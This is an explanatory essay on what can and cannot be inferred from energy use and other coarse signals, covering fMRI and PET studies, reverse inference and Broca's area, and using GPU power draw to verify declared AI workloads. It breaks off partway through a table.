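# Inferring mental content and intentions from energy use, timing and other coarse signals in brains and AI systems

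## What is measured and what is inferred

Brains and computers use energy, take time and give off heat as they work. Instruments can record these signals from outside, and people then infer what the brain or machine was doing, and sometimes why. Neuroscientists have long argued over how much can be inferred this way. Engineers and policy researchers now try to make similar inferences about artificial intelligence (AI) systems from electrical power, timing and the amount of computation.

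In September 2011, the New York Times ran an opinion piece by Martin Lindstrom, a branding consultant. Lindstrom (2011), in *You Love Your iPhone. Literally*, described scanning the brains of 16 people aged 18 to 25 while they saw or heard a ringing, vibrating iPhone. The scans showed a burst of activity in the insular cortex, which Lindstrom linked to love and compassion, and he concluded that the subjects loved their phones. The newspaper later printed a reply that, according to Scientific American's *Suspect Science*, 45 neuroscientists had signed. Writing for the group, Poldrack (2011), in *NYT Letter to the Editor*, pointed out that the insular cortex is active in as many as a third of all brain imaging studies, and that decision-making research associates it more often with negative emotions than with positive ones. Neuroscience Marketing's *Do You REALLY Love Your iPhone?* quotes a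 more cautious interpretation from the neuroscientist Tal Yarkoni, that perhaps people were just paying more attention to iPhones.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used the electrical current of a single chip to tell whether it was training an AI model, running a finished one or doing something else. The method is meant for an inspector checking whether a company is keeping to an agreement about AI. Inferring from the current that the company is breaking the agreement is the same sort of step as inferring love from blood flow in the insular cortex.

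### Kind of work, content and intention

Inferences from coarse signals such as energy use and timing can concern three different things, and people often switch between them within an argument. The first is the kind of work under way, such as seeing, remembering or doing sums in a brain, or training a model, answering requests or rendering video on a chip. The second is the content of the work, such as which face, word or question it is about. The third is the intention behind it, meaning a goal or plan that explains an action and would guide behaviour in other circumstances too.

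Suppose a household electricity meter shows a heavy load switching on and off for an hour, in the rhythm of an electric oven's thermostat. This pattern is nearly enough to establish the kind of work being done, which is heating an oven. It is much weaker evidence of whether the oven holds a loaf or a chicken. It gives no evidence of the owner's intention, which may be to feed a family, test a recipe to sell, or warm the kitchen because the boiler has failed.

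The kind of work is easier to infer than its subject. Different kinds of work load tissue or circuits differently, so they tend to produce different totals, whereas two pieces of work of the same kind on different subjects can produce nearly the same total. Intention is harder still to infer because it includes what someone would have done in other circumstances. Knowing that the owner wanted a warm kitchen means knowing, among other things, that she would have left the oven off on a mild day, which a reading from a cold day does not show.

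Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, makes a similar distinction for AI chips. An operator declares what work a chip will run, and a monitor raises an alarm when the current stops looking like that work. An alarm shows a departure from the declaration, but it does not show that the chip was training a model, since other undeclared work also triggers it. Nor does it show that the operator broke the agreement, since the cause may be an honest mistake or a change that the job required. Kimpson compares the alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation.

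The same distinctions apply to the iPhone claim. The scan gave some evidence about the kind of processing in one region. The experimenters already knew that the processing concerned a phone, because they had chosen the sounds and pictures. Love is a lasting attitude and, like an intention, would have to persist in other situations. A few minutes of ringing phones are not much evidence about those situations.

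### Forward and reverse inference

Forward inference goes from a known process to the signal it produces, as when an experimenter asks people to do sums and records which parts of the brain respond. Reverse inference goes from an observed signal back to the process behind it. *Functional differentiation in the human ventromedial frontal lobe* defines forward inference as the probability of activity in a region given the psychological process, and reverse inference as the probability of the process given the activity. The forward probability can be high while the reverse probability is low. Lindstrom's argument depended on the reverse probability. In their letter, the neuroscientists objected that a brain region and a mental state rarely match one to one, a problem that Poldrack had earlier analysed for a language region.

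Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, connects the two directions. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that a hypothesis is true with the chance that it is false, so that a probability of 10 per cent becomes odds of 1 to 9:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Bayes factor = P(signal, if the process is present) ÷ P(signal, if the process is absent)

The prior odds are the odds before anyone looks at the signal, and they depend on how common the process is (the base rate). The Bayes factor is the number by which the evidence multiplies the prior odds to give the posterior odds.

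Suppose a brain region responds in 80 per cent of sessions in which people do mental arithmetic and in 20 per cent of other sessions, which gives a Bayes factor of 4. If people do arithmetic in 10 of 100 sessions, the region responds in 8 of those 10 and in 18 of the other 90. Arithmetic therefore accounts for 8 of the 26 responses, or about 31 per cent. A response raises the odds of arithmetic from 1:9 to 4:9, but arithmetic is still the less likely explanation. If half of the sessions had involved arithmetic, the same response would have made its probability 80 per cent. For this reason, *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* stresses that the prior probability always depends on the task people are doing in the scanner.

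The Bayes factor also measures selectivity, which is how much more often a signal appears when a mental process is present than when it is absent. Some brain structures respond in a great many tasks, and *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* notes that finding such a structure active gives little information about which function is engaged. The letter's upper figure, one third, can serve as a rough estimate of how often the insular cortex is active when nobody is feeling love. Even if the region were active every time somebody was, the Bayes factor would be at most 1 ÷ ⅓ = 3. That would raise prior odds of 1 to 20 that people love their phones to 3 to 20, a probability of about 13 per cent.

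When two explanations predict the same signal, observing it gives a Bayes factor of 1 and leaves their relative odds unchanged. For example, an oven draws much the same power whether it is baking bread or warming a kitchen. A more precise power meter would not distinguish the two uses, but looking inside the oven would.

### What brain scanners record

The scanner in the iPhone experiment detected changes in blood that follow from nerve-cell activity. It did not detect thoughts or the firing of nerve cells.

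The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses roughly 20 per cent of its energy, according to Larios, Sullere and Gu (2025), in *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*. It stores very little fuel, so it needs a constant supply from the blood. When neurons in one place become more active, the muscle around nearby small arteries relaxes, the arteries widen and more blood flows in. Physiologists still disagree about which cells carry the signal from neuron to artery. More oxygen arrives than the tissue burns, and some of the extra blood goes to less active tissue close by.

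Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) depends on that surplus. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, slightly disturbs a magnetic field once it has given up its oxygen, which weakens the signal the scanner picks up. Fresh blood flushes the oxygen-poor haemoglobin away and the signal strengthens. Researchers call this change the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. According to Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations*, blood flow typically rises by 30 to 50 per cent, oxygen use by 10 to 15 per cent, and the BOLD signal by less than 1 per cent. The signal peaks four to six seconds after the neurons become active and takes 12 to 20 seconds to return to its starting level.

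Because the change is so small, a single image shows very little. Researchers therefore have people switch between a task and a resting or comparison condition, often in blocks of 20 to 40 seconds, and test each small cube of the image (a voxel) for a signal that rises and falls with the task. A coloured patch on a published brain image marks a statistical difference between two conditions, and it may move if the researchers choose a different comparison.

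Blood flow can also change for reasons unrelated to thinking. Carbon dioxide widens blood vessels, so just holding one's breath can change the BOLD signal. Woodward, Driver and colleagues (2023) explain in *Assessment of brainstem function and haemodynamics by MRI* that carbon dioxide alters the signal more or less independently of what the neurons are doing. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) showed in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* that the signal does not always move in the same direction as the energy use it stands for.

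Positron emission tomography (PET) follows a radioactive tracer. Once in the bloodstream, the tracer decays and emits positrons, the positively charged counterparts of electrons. Each positron soon meets an electron, and the two produce a pair of gamma rays. A ring of detectors around the person registers the gamma rays, and a computer uses them to reconstruct where the tracer went. The tracer determines what the image shows. *The novel imaging methods in diagnosis and assessment of cerebrovascular diseases* lists water containing radioactive oxygen for blood flow, and fluorodeoxyglucose, a modified sugar, for glucose use. Cells take in the modified sugar like ordinary glucose but cannot process it fully, as *Imaging in Neuro-oncology* explains, so it builds up where cells are consuming the most glucose.

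PET therefore measures energy use more directly than fMRI does, but it is slow. The standard glucose method uses one injection and yields a single estimate for the whole scan. *Task-evoked deactivations* (Blazey, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer variant that uses a continuous infusion and can separate conditions lasting a few minutes each.

### What an AI chip is doing

Modern AI systems do most of their computation on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Every GPU operation involves both arithmetic and moving data out of the chip's memory. The two overlap, so the slower one determines how long the operation takes, as *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains. The balance between them affects how much power the chip draws.

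A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts the next token from the ones before it. Training sets the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp list three phases in each training step: the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions; the backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the errors; and the optimizer update, which changes the weights. Serving, which means running the trained model to answer requests, uses only the forward pass and does not change the weights. Attempts to detect training from power use rely on this difference. (The industry calls serving "inference", which is unrelated to forward and reverse inference.) According to *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), training uses massive clusters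 of GPUs, whereas a single GPU can be enough to serve a model of moderate size.

Serving has two phases. During prefill, the model reads the user's whole prompt in one parallel pass and stores intermediate results for each token for reuse. During decode, it generates the reply one token at a time, running the full model and reading the stored results at each step. Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy, while decode spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. As *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes, prefill is therefore short and draws more power, while decode takes many steps at lower power. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) gives 80 to 90 per cent of the chip's rated power for prefill and 40 to 60 per cent for decode.

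With a single user, a power recording would show a short peak, then lower power for about as long as the reply takes to write. But commercial servers usually process many people's requests together in a batch, so a GPU may be reading one person's prompt while it generates replies for a dozen others. According to Wilkins and colleagues, the GPU's power then depends largely on how many requests are active and whether a new prompt is among them. Operators can follow all this through telemetry, the machine's routine measurements of its own power, temperature, memory use and timing, but an outsider needs a probe on the power supply.

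### Totals and patterns

The BOLD signal, a PET image and a chip's power draw each sum or average over many separate processes. The BOLD signal follows the overall activity of large pools of neurons. As *Functional MRI of Auditory Responses in the Zebra Finch Forebrain* points out, it does not distinguish excitatory from inhibitory neurons or show what any individual neuron responds to.

A representation is a pattern of internal activity that carries information about something and that the system uses. For example, in a brain of four cells, cells 1 and 3 might fire at the sight of a cat and cells 2 and 4 at the sight of a dog. The pattern shows which animal the brain is seeing, but two cells are active either way, so an instrument that records only the total would give the same reading for both animals.

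A state that carries information counts as a system's representation only if the system uses that information. A GPU's temperature carries information about the chip's recent workload, but a language model does not use the temperature to compute the next token, so the temperature is not one of the model's representations.

Totals can still carry some information about content when the content affects the amount or timing of the work. A chip takes longer to generate a long essay than a yes or no. And if seeing a cat activated three cells instead of two, the total would be enough to tell the animals apart, provided somebody had already recorded which total went with which animal.

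## Whether mental work shows in the brain's energy use

In the early 1950s, physiologists at the University of Pennsylvania investigated whether a person uses more energy when thinking hard than at rest. They had some reason to expect this, because consciousness fails quickly when the brain runs short of oxygen, and patients with reduced consciousness use less oxygen than healthy people. But these observations show only that a brain needs oxygen to work at all. All of the oxygen might go to maintaining the tissue, with no extra needed for any particular thought. Mangold, a member of the group, had already found that oxygen use does not fall in natural sleep, which fitted the idea that the brain needs a fixed amount for upkeep.

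### The 1955 experiment

Sokoloff, Mangold and colleagues (1955), in *The Effect of Mental Arithmetic on Cerebral Circulation and Metabolism*, tested 13 healthy young men, all students or faculty members. Six were short of sleep because they had come for a sleep experiment and could not fall asleep in the apparatus. The researchers measured each man's brain blood flow and oxygen use twice, first while he lay as relaxed as he could and then while he solved arithmetic problems in his head. Someone began reading him the problems five minutes before the second measurement and continued throughout its ten minutes. A face mask kept him from speaking, so every problem had an answer from one to five that he could show on his fingers. After each answer, right or wrong, he heard a new problem without being told how he was doing.

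The nitrous oxide method gives one figure for the whole brain. The person breathes a little of the gas while researchers take blood from an artery and from the internal jugular vein, which drains the brain. The faster the gas level in the vein catches up with the level in the artery, the faster blood is flowing through the tissue. Oxygen use then follows from a simple product:

oxygen use = blood flow × (oxygen in arterial blood − oxygen in venous blood)

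At rest, every 100 grams of the men's brains received an average of 69 cubic centimetres of blood per minute and used 4.0 cubic centimetres of oxygen. The brain therefore took up about 5.8 of the 18.9 cubic centimetres of oxygen carried in each 100 cubic centimetres of blood.

During the arithmetic, average oxygen use was identical and blood flow did not change. These averages cover 11 of the 13 men, because the gas analysis failed for one and another froze and could not answer even the simplest problem.

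Other signals did change. Six men wore scalp electrodes, and their brain rhythms became faster and lower in voltage, which physiologists associated with a busier brain. The average pulse rose from 73 to 78 beats per minute, and blood pressure from 86 to 93 millimetres of mercury. The rise in blood pressure is weak evidence of an effect of arithmetic, because it was just as large in a comparison group who lay still for two measurements and grew uncomfortable. The pulse rose only in the men doing arithmetic, but nervousness could have raised it as easily as the arithmetic. The men behaved as though they were sitting an examination, and some apologised in advance for how badly they would do.

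Anxiety may have raised the resting measurement too. The men's resting oxygen use was 4.0, about a fifth higher than the 3.3 that the same researchers found in another group of young men. Sokoloff and colleagues suspected anxiety was the cause because the arithmetic group had been apprehensive from the start and they saw no other obvious difference between the groups. If they were right, the men were anxious both at rest and during the arithmetic, and a calmer baseline might have given a different result.

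The experiment also undercut an earlier reverse inference. Lennox had found more oxygen in jugular blood during reading and mental arithmetic in 10 of 15 cases, and had concluded that the brain's vessels were widening. Sokoloff's group pointed out that oxygen in the vein also depends on how much the artery delivers and how much the tissue uses, and Lennox had measured neither. When they measured all three, they found no rise in jugular oxygen and no extra blood flow.

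### Why the total might stay flat

The simplest explanation is that thinking takes no extra energy. A muscle does physical work when it lifts a weight, and it uses oxygen to do so, but it is not obvious what physical work a person does when adding two numbers mentally. On this view, the brain uses oxygen to maintain itself, and people lose consciousness when that maintenance fails.

Sokoloff and colleagues also described three ways thinking could require energy without changing the brain's total energy use. If the brain normally wastes much of its energy supply, it might convert more of that supply into useful work. Lower activity in some areas might offset higher activity in others. Or the neurons engaged in arithmetic might be such a small part of the brain that even their maximum activity would not show up in a crude measurement of the whole.

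Whether thought can be detected from outside by measuring energy use depends on which of these explanations is right. If thinking uses no energy, even the most precise energy measurement won't detect it. If activity moves from one part of the brain to another, regional measurements could detect it where whole-brain measurements fail. If the active fraction of the brain is small, a more precise whole-brain measurement might be enough.

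### Glucose, blood flow and oxygen

Four decades later, Madsen, Hasselbalch and colleagues (1995), in *Persistent resetting of the cerebral oxygen/glucose uptake ratio by brain activation*, repeated the whole-brain measurement with a different task and also measured glucose use. Their volunteers did the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which a person must use feedback to work out the rule for sorting a pack of cards and notice when the rule changes. Oxygen use again stayed flat, but blood flow and glucose use both rose by 12 per cent.

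Completely burning one molecule of glucose takes six molecules of oxygen. The volunteers' brains consumed 6.0 molecules of oxygen per molecule of glucose at rest and 5.4 during the card sorting, so during the task they took up more glucose than they burned. Only a small fraction of the excess left the brain as lactate, which cells make when they break down glucose without oxygen.

A 12 per cent rise in glucose use is poor evidence of what a person is doing at a given moment, although it looks like the sign of mental work that the 1955 experiment missed. The altered ratio lasted for at least 40 minutes after the task ended, so somebody who had finished sorting the cards half an hour earlier would have much the same ratio as somebody still sorting them. Physical effort can also change the ratio. Physiology News reports a fall to about 3.7 during maximal exercise, far larger than the fall during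 card sorting.

A 12 per cent rise in the brain's glucose use can increase its energy supply by much less than 12 per cent. Cells get roughly 30 molecules of ATP, the compound that powers most of their work, from each glucose molecule they burn with oxygen, but only 2 from each one they break down without it. If the brain broke down all of the extra glucose without oxygen, its energy supply would grow by 12 × 2 ÷ 30, or 0.8 per cent.

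Scans of single regions had already shown a much stronger version of this pattern. In *Nonoxidative glucose consumption during focal physiologic neural activity* (1988), Fox and colleagues used PET to measure glucose uptake, oxygen use and blood flow where neurons became active. Glucose uptake rose by 51 per cent and blood flow by 50 per cent, but oxygen use rose by only 5 per cent. At rest the tissue consumed 4.1 molecules of oxygen for each molecule of glucose. These figures imply that during activity it consumed only about 0.4 extra molecules of oxygen for each extra molecule of glucose. The researchers concluded that brief bursts of neural activity use much less energy than physiologists had believed, and that local blood flow rises for reasons other than supplying oxygen.

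That conclusion implies that blood flow is a sensitive sign of local activity but a poor measure of how much energy that activity uses. The Transmitter's *Arousal neurons' activity explains brain's blood flow dynamics in mice* describes findings that also link blood flow to an animal's level of arousal, so experimenters would need to account for arousal before interpreting changes in flow as local neural activity.

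Physiologists still dispute whether active tissue uses so little extra oxygen. Schurr (2025), in *Where Is the Oxygen?*, calls the idea a mirage and objects that the studies behind it estimated oxygen use from blood flow or blood oxygenation and never measured oxygen in the tissue. Schurr relies heavily on a 1997 experiment in which Hu and Wilson put tiny sensors into the brains of living rats and stimulated a nerve pathway ten times at two-minute intervals. Oxygen, glucose and lactate all dipped after each stimulation. A critic whom Schurr quotes replies that a concentration depends on both supply and consumption, so a dip does not show how fast cells are consuming a substance. The rat experiment is good evidence that active tissue uses oxygen, but it does not show that the amount is large compared with what the whole brain uses anyway, which is what the experiments of 1955 and 1995 tested.

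### How little a task adds

Hans Berger, who introduced the recording of electrical rhythms from the human scalp in 1929, warned against high hopes of seeing intellectual work in them. He thought such work added only a little to the cortex's constant activity. Raichle (2015) quotes this warning in *The restless brain* and reaches a similar view of energy use. The extra energy used when brain activity changes is often less than 5 per cent of the baseline. Raichle credits Sokoloff's group with first observing how little tasks change the brain's energy use.

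*Synapses*, a review of the energy demands of nerve connections, puts the brain's resting oxygen use at about 49 millilitres a minute, out of 250 for the whole body. A task that raised consumption by 5 per cent across the entire brain would add about 2.5 millilitres a minute, but the same rise in only a tenth of the brain would add 0.25 millilitres, or half of 1 per cent of the brain's total. Resting consumption differed by a fifth between two groups of healthy young men, so a change that small would be very hard to find. Anaesthesia lowers consumption greatly. Total energy use can therefore help to distinguish an anaesthetised brain from a waking one, but it gives almost no indication of whether a waking person is doing arithmetic.

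Most of the brain's baseline energy use appears to support signalling between neurons rather than upkeep. For about a decade after PET and fMRI came into use, many neuroscientists thought the reverse. According to *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies*, they inferred from the small rise in oxygen use, among other things, that signalling took only a few per cent of the brain's energy. Later estimates are far higher. Raichle gives 60 to 80 per cent, but cautions that the estimates leave out some kinds of cell and probably understate the energy used to replace worn-out proteins. If most of the energy does go on signalling, it is hard to maintain that thinking uses none. The total more likely stays flat because signalling never stops, and most of it continues when a person lies still with nothing to do.

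Sokoloff and colleagues had foreseen part of this difficulty, that people cannot empty their minds on request. They answered that the scalp recordings showed a typical resting pattern before the arithmetic and a different one during it. The recordings show that the brain's state changed, but they cannot show that the brain was doing less before the arithmetic began.

There is good evidence that activity also shifts between brain regions. Raichle routinely collected resting scans in his PET experiments, and later began subtracting the task scans from them instead of the other way round. Whatever the task, a region near the middle of the back of the brain was less active during it than at rest. His colleague Shulman then pooled nine PET studies with 134 participants and found a set of areas that become less active when people attend to something outside themselves. Neuroscientists now call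 this set the default mode network. These decreases must offset some of the increases elsewhere, though nobody has shown that the two cancel exactly.

There is a similar dispute about glucose. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* describes researchers who conclude from steady glucose levels in the general circulation that mental effort uses no energy beyond the baseline. It counters with animal studies in which tasks depleted glucose in particular brain regions, in some cases without changing levels in the circulation. As with whole-brain oxygen, a steady overall level does not rule out local changes.

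Some of the cancelling happens between neighbouring neurons, so even a regional scan would miss it. Schölvinck, Howarth and Attwell (2008), in *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception*, estimated how much from recordings of single neurons in monkeys. In one task the animal watched moving dots. When the dots moved at random, neurons in an area that analyses motion fired about 20 times a second. When 14 per cent of the dots moved together, enough for a viewer to name the direction correctly 82 per cent of the time, neurons tuned to that direction sped up to about 25.5 and those tuned to the opposite direction slowed to about 18.5. Averaged over neurons tuned to every direction, the rate was 21.4, a rise of 7 per cent. Because a quarter to a half of the brain's energy use does not vary with firing, energy use would rise by only 3.5 to about 5 per cent.

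The same calculation for touch gave an increase in firing of only 0.57 per cent when the animal could just tell two vibrations apart. For hearing, it gave a decrease of about 8 per cent in the firing of auditory cortex neurons when a sequence of tones sounded like two streams rather than one. Schölvinck and colleagues concluded that perceiving something new changes local energy use by less than 6 per cent, and that BOLD imaging may fail to detect it. These results were calculated from firing rates and an assumed energy budget, not from direct measurements of the animals' energy use. They still show how a total can hide a pattern, since adding the faster and slower neurons together removes most of the difference that reveals the direction of the dots.

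Of the four explanations from 1955, redistribution and a small active fraction have the most support, and they work together. It is less clear whether the brain also becomes more efficient. The extra glucose in the card-sorting experiment shows that the mixture of fuels changes, but it doesn't show that the brain gets more useful work out of the same energy.

### When oxygen use rises and the BOLD signal falls

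Most fMRI studies compare regions rather than whole brains, so they aren't undermined if the brain's total energy use stays flat. They assume that a stronger BOLD signal in a region means more neural activity there and a weaker one means less. Epp and colleagues tested this assumption by measuring both the BOLD signal and oxygen use in 40 people in a single session.

In the calculation condition, people completed number series such as 33, 38, 48, where the gaps grow from 5 to 10 to 15, so the answer is 63. In the memory condition, a cue word prompted them to recall an event from their own lives. In an easy control task, they decided whether the first letter in a row was a vowel, and in the resting condition they looked at a cross. Thirty people did all four. The other ten did only the calculation and control tasks and had an additional scan to measure changes in blood volume.

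The researchers estimated oxygen use on the same principle as Sokoloff's group, but voxel by voxel and without sampling the jugular vein:

oxygen use = blood flow × extraction fraction × oxygen content of arterial blood

The extraction fraction, the share of arriving oxygen that the tissue removes, averaged 0.39 in grey matter. The researchers calculated it from the magnetic effect of oxygen-poor haemoglobin and the volume of blood in each voxel. They measured blood flow by magnetically labelling blood on its way into the brain.

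Where calculation strengthened the BOLD signal, the averages looked much as textbooks would predict. The signal rose by 0.37 per cent, blood flow by 6.5 per cent and oxygen use by 3.1 per cent. Where calculation weakened the signal, average blood flow and oxygen use hardly changed. To find out why, Epp and colleagues picked out voxels in which the signal rose during the memory task and fell during calculation. Any peculiarity of the local blood vessels should then have affected both measurements. Compared with the control task, these voxels changed as follows:

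| | Memory task | Calculation task |
|---|---|---|
| BOLD signal | +0.32% | −0.29% |
| Blood flow | +5.94% | −0.47% |
| Oxygen use | +3.54% | +1.68% |

Oxygen use rose in both tasks, although the BOLD signal rose in the memory task and fell during calculation. Some rough figures show how this can happen. Suppose 100 units of oxygen reach a voxel during the control task and the tissue removes 39, so the departing blood keeps 61 per cent of its oxygen. In the memory task, about 106 units arrive and the tissue removes 40.4, so the blood keeps nearly 62 per cent. With less oxygen-poor haemoglobin in the voxel, the signal strengthens. During calculation, only 99.5 units arrive and the tissue removes 39.7, so the blood keeps about 60 per cent. The signal weakens even though the tissue is using more oxygen than in the control task.

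The BOLD signal therefore depends on whether blood flow outpaces consumption. A standard equation called the Davis model expresses this as

BOLD change = M × [1 − F^(α−β) × R^β]

where F is the new blood flow divided by the old and R is the same ratio for oxygen use. M is the largest change the signal could show, α relates blood volume to blood flow, and β reflects the arrangement of small vessels. Epp and colleagues plotted the model with M = 5.5 per cent, α = 0.23 and β = 1.3. If oxygen use rises by 23 per cent and blood flow by only 5 per cent, the bracket becomes 1 − 0.949 × 1.309, and the signal falls by 1.3 per cent. With the same rise in oxygen use and a 50 per cent rise in flow, the signal would increase by about 0.8 per cent.

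Epp and colleagues found that oxygen use and the BOLD signal often changed in opposite directions in voxels that responded to calculation. Oxygen use fell in 31 per cent of the voxels where the signal rose and rose in 66 per cent of those where it fell, so the two measures disagreed in about 40 per cent overall. Comparing the memory task with the control task gave 12 and 54 per cent. A replication with ten new people, in which the different scans had matching voxel sizes, gave 40 per cent for both. Voxels where the measures disagreed tended to have a lower oxygen extraction fraction to begin with. Epp and colleagues suggest that such tissue has oxygen to spare and can meet extra demand by taking more from the blood already passing through.

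### How much of the disagreement is noise

The estimate of oxygen use multiplies several uncertain measurements, and it varied widely between people. Epp and colleagues used the average across people to decide whether the BOLD signal and oxygen use agreed in each voxel, without testing whether that average differed reliably from zero. In a simulation published in 2026, Huth used effect sizes from the study, made the two measures agree perfectly, and then added moderate noise. About 40 per cent of the simulated voxels appeared to disagree.

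Measurement noise alone can make oxygen use appear to fall in voxels where it actually rises. Suppose oxygen use rises by 1 per cent in many voxels, but the average for each voxel has a standard error of 4 percentage points. About 40 per cent of those averages will be below zero, and in each of those voxels oxygen use will seem to contradict a rising BOLD signal.

*Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, published in eLife in 2026 with its reviewers' reports, reanalysed the original data from the 38 of 40 people whose files were complete. Using averages alone, as Epp and colleagues had, it found that the BOLD signal and oxygen use changed in opposite directions in about 35 per cent of the voxels that responded to calculation. It then tested whether the change in oxygen use in each voxel was statistically distinguishable from zero. In 77.2 per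 cent of the 19,190 voxels it was not, so they could not be classified either way. Oxygen use changed in the same direction as the BOLD signal in 17.4 per cent and in the opposite direction in 5.4 per cent.

| BOLD response | Oxygen use agreed | Oxygen use disagreed | Could not be classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 26.0% | 0.4% | 73.6% |
| Falling | 1.7% | 14.6% | 83.7% |

Under a stricter test, a voxel counted as agreeing or disagreeing only if the two signs matched in significantly more or fewer than half of the individual people. Only 65 voxels agreed and 10 disagreed. The test uses only the direction of each change, not its size, so a slight rise in one person's oxygen use counts as much as a large rise in another's. One of the eLife reviewers objected to it for this reason, and the low counts mostly confirm that individual estimates are unreliable.

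The eLife reanalysis does not support the claim that about 40 per cent of responding voxels show a reversal. Where BOLD signals rose, almost no disagreement with oxygen use remains once the uncertain voxels are excluded. Where BOLD signals fell and oxygen use changed reliably, oxygen use rose more than eight times as often as it fell. Random noise around a genuine decrease would not produce that pattern, and earlier studies that combined PET with fMRI had also found falling signals without falling metabolism. A consistent measurement error could still produce the pattern. A reviewer suggested that the method might overestimate blood volume and underestimate flow in voxels with a lot of arterial blood, which would distort the estimate of oxygen use in the same direction each time.

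The reviewers also warned against reading too much into the 77.2 per cent. A non-significant result may mean that oxygen use did not change, or that the study had too few people to detect a change. If oxygen use truly stayed level in many voxels where the BOLD signal rose, that would itself be a physiological finding and would not support the usual interpretation of the signal. One reviewer asked whether the reanalysis had added to the uncertainty by how it calculated oxygen use, and whether its different voxel selection had lowered the count of disagreements. Other critics have questioned the models behind the oxygen estimates and the selection of voxels in the original study. Chen and colleagues have published a comment on that study in Nature Neuroscience.

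Both sides of this dispute infer neural activity from oxygen use rather than recording neurons. *Simultaneous single-cell calcium imaging of neuronal population activity and brain-wide BOLD fMRI* compared neural activity with the BOLD signal more directly in awake mice, using a microscope that works inside a scanner. Neurons close to blood vessels often became less active as the local BOLD signal rose. Those farther away varied more, and many became more active as the signal rose. The BOLD signal in a voxel can therefore rise while some of the neurons there become less active.

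When it announced the original findings, the Technical University of Munich (2025) looked forward to brain maps that would show each region's oxygen use instead of relying on assumptions about blood flow. Such maps would measure energy use more directly than the BOLD signal does, but with the present method they would also be much noisier. In the voxels that responded to calculation, changes in oxygen use, relative to their average, varied more than twice as much between people as changes in the BOLD signal did.

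## Inferring language processing from activity in Broca's area

Even if researchers settled the dispute over BOLD and oxygen use and agreed that a stronger signal in a region meant busier neurons there, they would still have to work out what those neurons were doing. This is difficult even for Broca's area, towards the back of the lower left frontal lobe, which neurologists have linked to speech since the nineteenth century. Ivanova, Riès and Llorens (2025), in *Revisiting a 150-year-old conundrum on the role of Broca's area*, describe a continuing debate about its role in language.

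In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack used Broca's area to test how much reverse inference can show. He had noticed that in nearly every imaging paper, including his own, researchers explained unexpected activity by citing what other studies had found in the same place. Some papers depended on this kind of inference. One team saw activity in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, when people punished cheats in an economic game, and inferred that punishing was rewarding. Another compared mother rats suckling pups with rats on cocaine, and concluded from activity in the striatum that suckling was more rewarding.

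### An invalid argument that can still be evidence

Applied to Broca's area, the argument runs:

1. When people process language, Broca's area is active.
2. Broca's area was active while people did this task.
3. Therefore the task involves processing language.

Inferring language processing from activity in Broca's area is a logical mistake called affirming the consequent, because something other than language might also activate the area. The inference would be valid if Broca's area were active only when people process language, but brain regions are rarely that exclusive.

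An argument can be invalid and still provide evidence. In Poldrack's example, it rains on 20 per cent of days, clouds appear on 30 per cent, and rain never falls without clouds. Seeing clouds raises the probability of rain from 20 to 67 per cent (0.2 ÷ 0.3), though it doesn't prove that it is raining. After his paper came out, the phrase "reverse inference fallacy" spread through peer reviews, to his regret. In *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, Poldrack (2013) points out that he never called the practice wholly fallacious and had been trying to measure its limited usefulness.

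### Counting the experiments

To measure it for Broca's area, Poldrack used BrainMap, a database that in September 2005 held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. Each comparison contrasts two conditions and lists the places where activity differed. He centred a cube 20 millimetres wide on a point that an earlier experiment had found active when people processed either the sounds or the meanings of words. The database then gave the number of comparisons with activity inside the cube:

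| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The area was active in 19.1 per cent of the language comparisons and 8.5 per cent of the others. The Bayes factor is the first figure divided by the second:

(166 ÷ 869) ÷ (199 ÷ 2,353) ≈ 2.3

If language processing is as likely as not beforehand, activity in Broca's area raises its odds from 1:1 to 2.3:1 and its probability from 0.5 to 0.69. The Bayes factor is therefore 2.3. By a convention that Poldrack attributes to Harold Jeffreys, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong.

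A prior of 0.5 is generous. Researchers mostly use reverse inference when they did not design the task to engage the process in question, so the process is fairly unlikely to begin with. With a prior of 0.1, a Bayes factor of 2.3 raises the odds from 1:9 to 2.3:9 and the probability to only 0.20, so language processing is still unlikely after the scan. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.95 would take a Bayes factor of 171.

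Inactivity in Broca's area is even weaker evidence against language processing. The area was inactive in 81 per cent of language comparisons and 92 per cent of the others, so seeing no activity has a Bayes factor of 0.88 and lowers a prior of 0.5 only to 0.47. This is probably partly because a comparison between two language tasks subtracts the activity they share.

The figure of 2.3 describes the database fairly precisely. Sampling error would put it between about 1.9 and 2.7 if the comparisons were independent, though they are not quite, because many come from the same paper. The figure is less reliable as a description of the brain, because the 2,353 other comparisons depend on which experiments researchers chose to run and BrainMap happened to include. A database with more studies of memory and fewer of vision could give a different factor. Poldrack listed this kind of selection bias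 among the questions for future research.

### Region size and selectivity

Poldrack repeated the search with cubes of four sizes around the same point. The last two columns apply Bayes' rule to his results:

| Width of cube | Bayes factor | Probability from a prior of 0.5 | Probability from a prior of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
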